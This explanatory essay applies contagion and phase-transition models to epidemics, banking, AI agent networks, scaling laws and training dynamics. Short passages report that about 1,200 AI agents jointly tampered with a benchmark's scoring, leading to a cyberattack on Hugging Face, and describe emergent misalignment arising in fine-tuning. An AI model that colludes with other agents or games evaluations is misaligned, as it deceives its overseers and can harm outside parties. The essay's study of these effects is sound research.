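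An R above 1 doesn't guarantee a large outbreak, because the first few cases may happen to infect nobody. If R is 1.5 and chance alone decides how many people each patient infects, about 42 percent of outbreaks that start with one case die out.

The formula is also very sensitive to small changes in R near the threshold. An estimate of 0.9 for R, give or take 0.08, implies an average outbreak of 6 to 50 cases.

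### Where an epidemic goes next

In 2013 the physicists Dirk Brockmann and Dirk Helbing proposed a simple way to predict when a disease would reach each country, using an "effective distance" based on air traffic. Distance on a map is a poor guide because passengers can carry a disease from London to New York before it reaches a Welsh village. If a share P of the passengers leaving one airport fly to another, the effective distance from the first to the second is 1 − ln P. A destination that takes 10 percent of passengers is 3.3 away, and one that takes 0.1 percent is 7.9 away. If the 0.1 percent destination can also be reached through a hub in two 10 percent hops, that route has a length of 6.6, so the disease would probably arrive through the hub before it arrived on a direct flight.

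On this scale the disease spreads at a roughly constant speed, as *Saving Human Lives* (2014) explains. If it takes 30 days to reach a city at distance 5, it should take about 60 to reach one at distance 10. The order of arrival depends only on the flight network, so a forecaster can predict it before knowing how contagious the disease is. To predict dates, the forecaster must also measure the speed.

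Brockmann and Helbing tested the method on the 2003 SARS and 2009 swine flu epidemics after both had happened. But they calculated the distances from air traffic rather than the epidemics themselves, so they had much less room to tune the result than someone who fits a crash formula to prices.

The method doesn't work for every kind of contagion. *Topological data analysis of contagion maps for examining spreading processes on networks* (2014) studied a model in which people adopt something only after enough of their neighbours have, and found that the pattern of spread depended strongly on how many neighbours were enough. AI agents that follow a majority behave in a similar way, so a map of which agents talk to each other may not be enough to predict where an error will spread next.

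### How well COVID-19 forecasts did

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub is one of the best tests of epidemic forecasting, because it collected forecasts before the outcomes were known and compared them with a baseline in which deaths stayed at the previous week's level. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. Each forecast gave ranges as well as a best guess, and the score penalised both wide ranges and ranges that missed the actual number of deaths.

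Of the 26 individual models compared with this baseline, 17 beat it. The worst had more than three times the baseline's error. A forecast that combined the teams' submissions had 39 percent less error than the baseline and did better than any individual model. It rarely gave the best forecast for a particular state and week, but it was seldom far off.

One entry, a physics-style model from the physicist Alessandro Vespignani's group, simulates how travellers carry a disease between places. It had 23 percent less error than the baseline, though seven other individual models did better. Its 95 percent ranges contained the actual number of deaths only 71 percent of the time. The top models included some that simulated transmission and others that mostly extrapolated trends, so a realistic mechanism did not guarantee a better forecast.

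A model can be more useful at longer range even though its forecasts are less accurate. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 percent more error than forecasts one week ahead, but the baseline's error nearly doubled, so 19 models beat it at four weeks and only 11 at one week.

The models were least accurate when hospitals most needed them. They generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. People and governments change R when they respond to an epidemic, which is an example of the Lucas critique. Only seven of the models explicitly assumed that such behaviour would change during the forecast period.

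### Banks before and after 2008

The first models of bank contagion treated a failure much like an infection. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of capital and has lent $10 billion to a bank that fails. If it recovers 60 percent of the loan, it loses $4 billion and survives. If it recovers 40 percent, it loses $6 billion and fails too, which may bring down the banks that lent to it. Researchers at central banks ran this calculation on real or estimated loans between banks, assuming that one bank failed at a time.

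*Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (August 2007) reviewed simulations of how bank failures spread, as the financial crisis was beginning. It found that contagious failures were unlikely but could destroy a substantial part of a banking system. The updated review, *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011), reports little contagion in studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland. In the worst realistic cases simulated for Belgium, Italy, Britain and Germany, contagion destroyed between 15 and 20 percent of banking assets, not counting those of the bank that failed first.

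Upper writes that these models "clearly did not predict the crisis". They probably wouldn't have predicted the effects of Lehman Brothers' collapse in September 2008 either. No major institution failed because of what Lehman owed it. Banks stopped lending because they didn't know which other banks were in trouble, but the simulated banks did nothing as trouble spread. Most of the simulations also left out runs by depositors, forced sales that push down the prices of everyone's assets, and shocks that hit many banks at once.

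Two studies of Swiss banks show that estimates of contagion can depend heavily on which channel is modelled. In 2006 Jeannette Müller simulated all Swiss banks calling in their loans to each other. Banks with almost 90 percent of the system's assets ran out of cash, but those that became insolvent held just under 5 percent. An earlier study that followed only losses on loans had found little danger.

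After the crisis, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May combined several of these channels in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011). They drew on a model from *Systemic risk* (May and Arinaminpathy, 2009) that treats every bank as average, just as the copying rule treats every person as average. When a bank fails, its creditors share the loss, so each round of losses on loans tends to be weaker than the last. Falling asset prices have the opposite effect. Each failure leads to more sales, which lower prices further and weaken every bank that holds the same assets, so R in effect rises as the crisis goes on.

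They also showed why it can be dangerous for banks to resemble each other. Suppose there are two banks and two unrelated assets, and a bank that holds only one asset has a 1 percent chance of failing. If each bank holds a different asset, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If each bank splits its holdings equally between the two assets, its own chance of failing drops to 1 in 5,000. But the banks now fail together, so the chance that both fail and the system collapses doubles to 1 in 5,000.

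Haldane and May recommended that the largest and best-connected banks hold more capital. The physicist Neil Johnson objected that nobody should base policy on a toy model before testing it statistically. He asked whether people would fly in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a 747, as Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* reports. His objection is fair when it comes to setting the amount, because regulators can't use the model to calculate how much capital is enough. But the recommendation depends only on the weaker claim that some banks' failures do more damage than others, and regulators did introduce extra capital requirements for the largest and best-connected banks.

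Later stress tests included more of the missing behaviour. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a market shock. It then worked out the combined effect of their answers and asked them again. Asking firms directly shows how they expect to behave, though they may act differently in a real panic. Researchers also began to simulate many possible networks of loans. In *Assessing interbank contagion using simulated networks*, contagion was negligible in most networks and severe in a few, so an average would hide the danger.

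### A forecast that got the economy right

On 21 May 2020, a group at Oxford forecast in *Production networks and epidemic spreading* that Britain's output in the second quarter would be 21.5 percent below its level at the end of 2019. The Office for National Statistics first put the fall at 22.1 percent. The median forecast by other institutions in May was a fall of 16.6 percent, and the Bank of England forecast 30 percent. The group published its figure before the official estimate, so this was a genuine forecast, although more than half of the quarter had passed.

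The group, which included the physicist Doyne Farmer, modelled the economy as 55 industries that buy from one another. Every simulated day, each industry orders supplies and produces as much as its workers and stocks allow. The lockdown reduces the workforce of some industries and the demand for other industries' products, and shortages then spread along the supply chains.

The model's predictions depend heavily on which inputs each industry can do without. Steelmakers buy restaurant meals as well as iron, and in a standard model that treats every input as essential, steel production would stop when restaurants close. The group therefore had industry analysts rate whether each industry could keep going for two months without each of its inputs. The model would have predicted a fall of about 50 percent if it had treated every input as essential and used the most severe assumptions about the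 lockdown.

Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, examined how much of their success was luck by rerunning the model with 30 combinations of assumptions. Two predicted a collapse, and the rest missed total output by up to about 10 percentage points in either direction. The version closest to the original forecast, which used better data on inventories, missed by 2.5 points, so the original error of 0.6 points was partly luck. Forecasts for single industries missed by about 14 points on average, and the revised model still did badly on air transport and car making. One success also can't show how the model would do in another recession.

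Even so, the forecast had two advantages that a forecast of a market crash lacks. Government statistics showed what each industry bought from the others, and the lockdown had already begun, so the group only had to work out the consequences of the shock, not when it would come. A similar forecast for AI would predict which services would stop if a widely used model went offline for two days. This would require a record of which companies depend on that model and how long each can manage without it.

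### Do errors spread between AI agents?

The largest public record of AI agents talking to each other comes from Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 and lets only AI agents post. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) analysed its first week. Posts that drew any comments got an average of 5.57 direct comments, each of those comments got an average of 0.153 replies, and each of those replies got 0.008. Conversations therefore died out quickly, with a reproduction number (R) far below 1. About 10 percent of comments received a reply, compared with 36 percent in a sample from Reddit.

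Eziz checks the branching formula by dividing 5.57, the average number of direct replies per thread, by 1 − 0.154, where 0.154 is an estimate of R based on how quickly deep threads become rare. This gives 6.6 comments per thread, close to the actual 6.43. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because direct replies make up most of the total whatever R is. R also fell sharply from one level to the next, although the formula assumes it is constant.

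A low R for replies also doesn't mean a low R for errors. An agent can act on a false claim without replying to it, or reply only to correct it. To measure how errors spread, researchers have to plant one and see which agents adopt it.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) tested how an error spreads in groups of six agents running Grok 4.3. One agent reported a wrong answer to its neighbours, who had the right answer and saw how reliable each source was. A third of the neighbours adopted the error. The first agent therefore misled an average of 0.67 others when it had two neighbours and 1.67 when it had five.

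The experimenters had largely determined the apparent threshold at three neighbours in advance. They labelled the wrong report 80 percent reliable and gave each agent's own answer one of six ratings, two of which were lower. The agents always followed the higher rating, which produces an adoption rate of one third. Other ratings would have moved the threshold. Even with an R of 1.67, the error spread to only a third of the other agents, because the rest had ratings that kept them from adopting it.

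*Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how much one agent's preferences when judging answers shift another agent's. The average influence was 0.20, where zero means no influence. The procedure still gave 0.13 when coin flips replaced the agents' judgments, so most of the measured influence could be noise. The study also had only two runs.

When agents influence each other unequally, the counterpart of R is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows each round. *Contagion Networks* puts this factor at 1.39 for three fully connected agents and concludes that they would cascade. But if each agent influenced each of the others by 0.2, the factor would be only about 0.4. The paper seems to get 1.39 by counting each agent's influence on itself as 1. With that method, any positive influence between agents would put the group above the threshold of 1, even the 0.13 from coin flips.

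These experiments don't show that agents in real use are safe from cascades. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which opinion thresholds vary with the model and the network, and also describes a serious case from real use. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and together tampered with the scoring of a benchmark. This led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. R can't be calculated from the number of messages alone. To estimate it, an investigator would have to trace which agents took up the plan because they heard of it and which would have thought of it anyway.

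### Failing together without contagion

Agents can fail together even if they never communicate, because they share training data, a model or a source of news. Suppose N agents make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between any two. The variance of their average error is

σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

Only the first part shrinks as N grows. If ρ is 0.5, a million agents are no better than two independent ones.

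Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a correlation of about this size. They gave seven language models 64 market situations and measured the part of each model's trading that didn't depend on how far the price was from its true value. Averaging over any number of models could remove only about half of the variance. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, and whether the same company had built both made no significant difference. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence that correlation rises with capability than 21 independent pairs would be.

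Correlated errors are also easy to misread, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Comparing the models with human forecasters on the same questions would help show how much of this correlation is specific to AI. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that a measure of excess agreement depends on the baseline. Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they agree 58 percent of the time. If instead they each get 95 percent right on an easy half of the questions and 45 percent right on a hard half, with unrelated errors within each half, they agree about 70 percent of the time without sharing any flaw.

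Shared behaviour can help when the information is good. Ross and colleagues put language models into a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The more language models took part, the closer the price stayed to its true value. Then they gave every agent the same misleading commentary, saying that the published estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market with only language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. This was a harsh test, because all eight comments agreed and told the agents to trade on the lower value.

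Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, used a less forceful prompt. They told three models that they held 300 shares in a company and showed them recent prices, sometimes with an unsourced headline about a fraud investigation. They also tested the models on real hoaxes, including a fake Eli Lilly tweet from 2022. The table shows how often each model sold.

| Model | Fraud headline | Price fall, no headline | Eli Lilly hoax |
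|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | Up to 89% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | Up to 33% | 97% |

Changing a few words could reverse a decision. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that Barack Obama had been injured in explosions at the White House. Gemini sold in 28 percent of trials when given the original tweet, which it often identified as a hoax. It sold in 96 percent of trials when Wang and Saxena replaced Obama's name with "the President".

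They then simulated a market with many agents that made these decisions. After the fraud headline, the price fell by at least 5 percent in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 percent with 150 and 92 percent with 200. With 300 or more agents, it fell that far in every run, whichever model they used. This threshold applies to a thinly traded stock and to agents that sell everything at once, so it isn't a general limit on how many agents a market can hold.

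These crashes needed little or no contagion. Luna never sold because of a price fall alone, so one agent's sale gave the others no reason to sell, but the market crashed anyway. A shared response to news can therefore cause a crash even when R is zero. DeepSeek's selling after price falls is contagion, because each sale lowers the price that the other agents see. In a separate test without a headline, 400 agents that sold into falling prices deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. In the simulations, both effects were removed by hard loss limits outside the model and automatic halts that didn't wait for the model to respond.

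Real markets may behave differently from simulated ones. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that in Federal Reserve experiments, language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. None of the studies it reviews measured herding among agents trading in live markets. *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends treating simulations mainly as a source of hypotheses.

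The data probably exist to test whether AI agents that share a model trade more alike in real markets. According to Wang and Saxena, the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September 2026. Economists have a standard measure of herding that compares the share of traders buying a stock with the share expected if they decided independently. A broker that knew which model each account used could calculate this measure after a piece of news, both for accounts that share a model and for accounts on different models. If the accounts sharing a model herded more, the difference would be a first estimate of how much a shared model adds to the risk.

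## Sudden changes in AI training

Physics-style claims about AI are easiest to test on models in training. Researchers can record every step of a training run, repeat it with different settings, and write down a forecast before it ends. They have become good at forecasting how well a model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting when it will suddenly acquire an ability or a harmful tendency.

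### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a probability p, and its loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens that actually come next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14 percent.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Jared Kaplan was then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University. When neither data nor computing power limited a model, the loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, dropping 5 percent with each doubling. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. This looks a little like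 universality, though Kaplan and colleagues point out that some of the constants depend on how the text is divided into tokens.

They also used their laws to recommend that developers with ten times the computing power train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. The largest models of the next two years mostly followed this pattern, growing while their training data stayed at about 300 billion tokens.

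Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this balance was wrong. Training makes smaller and smaller adjustments according to a schedule, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model. A loss read off partway through such a run is higher than the loss of a run planned to stop there, which distorted the comparison between short and long training. Hoffmann's team matched the schedule to the length of each run, trained more than 400 models, and fitted the formula

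L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since the next word is not always predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. The exponents a and b are similar, so the model and its data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computing power, the model should be about three times larger and train on about three times as much text.

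Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a model about four times larger than any they had used to fit the formula. Chinchilla used the same computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The table applies the formula to both models, with constants that other researchers later corrected.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited training | Total loss |
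|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla, whose unusual design was based on the theory, beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

The constants needed correcting because the fitting software had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from one of Hoffmann's graphs and repeated the fit. The original constants implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants gave about 20, which matches Hoffmann's two other methods and the ratio used for Chinchilla. The original error ranges were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team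 had probably made fewer than 500.

The advice on how to balance model size and training data therefore survived, but extrapolated losses are less reliable. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the original constants give a loss of 1.79 and the corrected ones give 1.88. That difference is about three times the calculated gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

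The best-known forecast is OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the company fitted a similar curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The forecast was very accurate. This was a proper out-of-sample test, but OpenAI published the forecast only with the result, and it would have had little reason to publicize a miss.

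### Where the laws stand now

Recent work supports the main pattern but casts more doubt on the details. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Hoffmann's key results hold under three ways of counting the parameters. But *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in one of Hoffmann's other methods. The usual procedure for fitting the five constants starts from 4,500 combinations of values and keeps the best result, but *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) warns that the answer can be ambiguous. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the exponents may not be universal and that the form of the law may itself be an artifact of the fitting.

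The constants also depend on how the models are trained. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of data and methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved benchmark scores as much as 12 times more computing power would have, and better models improved them as much as 3.7 times more would have. A curve fitted to the methods of 2019 would therefore have predicted 2025 results poorly.

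On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Cotra and Denain (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Nobody can derive such a change of pace from the formula alone, because it contains no dates. The change may also not be entirely real. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

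### Why a good loss forecast doesn't forecast abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide large changes in a single skill. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a calculation, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 5 to 90 percent. The model has gone from almost useless at arithmetic to fairly reliable, but its loss has fallen by only 0.003.

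Skills also respond differently to scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, stops improving on others and gets worse on the rest. Its method uses a neural network, trained on the past results of many models, to forecast accuracy. On 66 tasks, the forecasts were off by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. This is a useful improvement, but the average can hide a large error on an important task.

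Training after the initial stage further weakens the link between loss and capabilities. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, can greatly improve its abilities without lowering the loss from the first stage. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 even scored lower than o3, at 137, despite having a lower loss, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

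In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, still considers the loss an excellent research tool. But he warns that it would make a poor speed limit on its own, partly because companies could respond by doing more reinforcement learning. The Lucas critique also applies here, because a limit on the loss would change how the loss relates to ability.

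OpenAI has claimed that certain abilities appear at particular levels of loss. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and further "transformative capabilities" should come at 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the recent rate of progress, or roughly three years at the earlier rate. It helps that the forecast is public and numerical, but nobody can test it until OpenAI says which capabilities count as transformative. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the published losses by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

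### Are sudden abilities an illusion?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described many abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, which they called emergent. On tasks such as multi-step reasoning, models did no better than chance up to a certain size, then improved sharply. The performance curves resembled phase transitions. If they were phase transitions, experiments on small models might be no help in predicting what a larger one could do.

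Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all 20 of its tokens are right. If the chance of getting each token right is p, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p²⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
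| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

As the accuracy per token rises smoothly from 80 to 95 percent, the success rate on whole answers rises from about 1 percent to 36 percent. If a test scores only whole answers, the ability seems to appear suddenly, while giving credit for each correct token shows steady progress. A test with too few questions can also miss a low success rate entirely. At a success rate of 1.2 percent, a test needs about 260 questions to have a 95 percent chance of recording even one success.

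*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports that, across nineteen models, scores on a set of Korean reasoning problems stayed near zero until training passed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose sharply. A trend fitted to the smaller models correctly predicted how the larger ones would do on every intermediate step and failed only on the last. In one set of problems, the last step was simple division, which is hardly a new ability. Errors had probably built up over the earlier steps.

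The jumps can still be dangerous even if Schaeffer's argument is right. Someone who worries about AI-run cyberattacks cares about complete attacks, and if an attack takes 20 steps in a row, the rise from 1 to 36 percent is real. Schaeffer's argument does suggest that measuring the separate steps is a better way to see the rise coming. Even then, the forecast depends on how people use the model. If a model with 80 percent accuracy per step can notice each failure and try again once, its effective accuracy per step is 96 percent, and its chance of completing all 20 steps goes from 1 to 44 percent without further training.

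Some jumps remain after researchers change the scoring. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at many points during training. On two multiple-choice exams, results stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved. The same happened when they used a continuous measure, the probability given to the right answer. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. A loss threshold is better than a size threshold because it covers small models with long training as well as large ones with short training. But they found the thresholds from models that had already passed them, so the result doesn't predict the loss at which the next ability will appear.

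Chance may explain some of the remaining jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and found that some improved steadily with scale while others jumped. The chance that a run learns a skill can rise smoothly with scale even though each run either learns it or doesn't. Suppose the chance is 20 percent for a small model, 50 percent for a medium one and 80 percent for a large one. A company that trains one model of each size might first see the skill at any of the three sizes, and would easily mistake luck for a threshold. The evidence comes from toy models and partly retrained language models, because nobody can afford to train a frontier model dozens of times.

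Researchers largely agree that a jump in a score is not, by itself, evidence of a sudden change inside the model, but they have not established how many real changes of this kind there are. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time during training. Simultaneous changes like these are better evidence of a real reorganisation than a jump in a single test score, but the models were small and the researchers detected the change afterwards.

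### Grokking

The clearest sudden change in training is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. They trained small networks on parts of tables of arithmetic with remainders. For example, if the count starts again at 97, 90 + 10 equals 3. Within 1,000 steps, one network got nearly every training example right by memorising them, but it did badly on the rest of the table. After close to a million steps, it had learned the rule and got the rest right too.

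In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed such a network, which had a single layer and added numbers modulo 113. They found that it turned each number into an angle and added the angles using trigonometric identities. They then measured how much of this method was in place at each step of training. The method had developed gradually while the score on unseen examples stayed low, and the score jumped when the network discarded what it had memorised. This is good evidence for a mechanism, and it shows that steady progress can underlie a real jump. But the team could measure that progress only because they had already worked out the finished method.

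A simple argument explains the delay. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights a little at every step. Suppose memorising requires weights of total size V₁, the general rule needs only V₂, and decay shrinks the total at a rate γ per step. The time to get from one to the other is then

T = ln(V₁/V₂)/γ.

Halving the decay rate should double the delay before the jump. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites a theorem of the same form for delayed transitions, with matching upper and lower bounds. Researchers can use the formula to predict how changing a setting will affect the delay. But to forecast the first jump, they would need to know V₂, which is a property of a solution the network hasn't found yet.

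### Stages and singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more general account of why learning can proceed in stages. It compares the possible solutions by a quantity called the free energy,

F = nL + λ ln n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss, and λ measures how finely the weights must be tuned. If the loss may exceed its minimum by ε, the share of weight settings that are good enough shrinks in proportion to ε^λ. For a single weight w, a loss of w² gives a λ of 1/2, and a flatter loss of w⁴ gives 1/4. An ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting by how well it explains the data, favours the solution with the lowest F.

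Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 10. The simple solution is more probable when there are few examples, and the two are equally probable at about 9,100. With 8,000 examples the odds favour the simple solution by about 19,000 to 1, and with 10,000 they favour the complex one by about 2,700 to 1. A small, smooth increase in data therefore abruptly changes which solution is preferred, much as a small change in temperature melts ice.

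The theory considers all possible sets of weights, whereas real training adjusts one set step by step, so the theory applies only indirectly. Researchers estimate λ around the network's current weights and track how it changes during training. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues did this in 2024 for a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into stages, in which it learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and then how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The estimate of λ helped them locate stages that the loss curve barely showed. But they drew the boundaries after training ended, and forecasting them would have required the loss and λ of solutions the network had not yet reached.

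### Abrupt shifts during fine-tuning

The transitions most relevant to safety occur in fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. In 2025 researchers found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a very small change to the model. They left its original weights alone and added an adapter that depends on two lists of numbers. For a weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, such an adapter adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Everything it adds to the output points in one direction, so its effect is easy to follow. According to the summary in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, the model learned the harmful direction within a narrow window of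 training steps. The change appeared in the adapter's numbers and, when the researchers strengthened the adapter's effect, in the model's behaviour.

Turner's team found the pattern in three families of models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. These models are far larger than the networks used to study grokking but still much smaller than frontier models. The team detected the transition afterward from saved copies of the model and did not forecast the training step at which it would occur.

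Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch (2025) approached the same problem with order parameters. They described features of a model's answers in plain English, such as how well the answers fit human values or how wordy they are, and had another language model score them. They calculated how much of the total change in the answers each feature accounted for. This guards against the common mistake of treating an abrupt change in length or style as an increase in harmfulness.

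They also found that the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push the weights at a given step, peaked well before the behaviour changed. The peak might serve as a warning, and an engineer who stopped training there might prevent the shift. But the gradient norm can also peak for harmless reasons, so a fair test, as with the ecological warning signals, has to include harmless runs, such as fine-tuning on cooking recipes.

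*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* describes another proposed alarm, from Hennick and Corlouer (2026). The alarm uses a quantity modelled on heat capacity to detect critical slowing down before certain transitions in training. In a physical system, heat capacity reflects how much the energy fluctuates, and it can rise steeply near a phase transition. This alarm needs the same kind of test, on new models and with its threshold fixed in advance.

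A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can pause training every few steps, ask the model a fixed set of questions unrelated to the fine-tuning task, and go back to an earlier copy if the answers turn harmful. Research on abrupt shifts is already useful for deciding how often to test, since a harmful change that takes 20 steps can easily fall between two tests 200 steps apart.

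## A worked audit: a formula for when a chatbot turns harmful

Fine-tuning can make a model harmful by changing its weights, but a chatbot can also turn harmful partway through an answer while its weights stay the same. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have published a formula for n*, the number of acceptable outputs a language model produces before it tips to undesirable ones. Johnson previously objected that Haldane and May's toy model of banks needed statistical tests before anyone based policy on it, and it is fair to hold this formula to the same standard.

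The formula first appeared in April 2025, in Johnson and Huo's *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). George Washington University announced in a tip sheet, *New Paper Explores Jekyll and Hyde Tipping Point in AI*, that the formula could pinpoint the moment of tipping. The two physicists have since revised and extended it several times. One version, *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (2026), appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus.

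### How one attention head could tip

A language model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. The dot product of two vectors, found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results, is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. An attention head is a component that averages the vectors of the text so far, giving more weight to those with a larger dot product with the latest vector. Real models have many heads in many layers, but Johnson and Huo start with a single simplified head whose average directly determines the next output.

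The formula uses three vectors: A for the conversation so far, B for desirable output and D for undesirable output. Each can represent a single word or a group of sentences with similar meanings. The head computes its average, c, and produces B or D, whichever has the larger dot product with c.

At the start, c is simply A. If A·D is larger than A·B, the first output is undesirable and n* is 0. Otherwise the head produces B. Suppose it has now produced n copies of B. The latest item is a B, so each item's weight is proportional to exp(its dot product with B / T). T is an effective temperature that sets how evenly the head spreads its attention, and it is separate from the randomness setting that users can change. The average is then proportional to

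e^(A·B/T) A + n e^(B·B/T) B.

The output tips when this average has a larger dot product with D than with B, which means that

n e^(B·B/T) (B·D − B·B) > e^(A·B/T) (A·B − A·D).

The right-hand side is the conversation's pull towards desirable output, and it stays fixed. The left-hand side grows with every B, provided that B·D is larger than B·B. Solving for n gives

n* = [(A·B − A·D) / (B·D − B·B)] × e^((A·B − B·B)/T),

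rounded up to a whole number. If B·D is smaller than B·B, the output never tips.

Good output can push the head towards bad output only if D is a longer vector than B. If the two had the same length, B·D could not exceed B·B, and a delayed tip would be impossible. The formula therefore depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions.

### A worked example

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, illustrate the formula with A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). The dot products are A·B = 0.32, A·D = 0.21, B·B = 0.64 and B·D = 0.72, so

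n* = (0.11/0.08) × e^(−0.32/T) = 1.375 × e^(−0.32/T).

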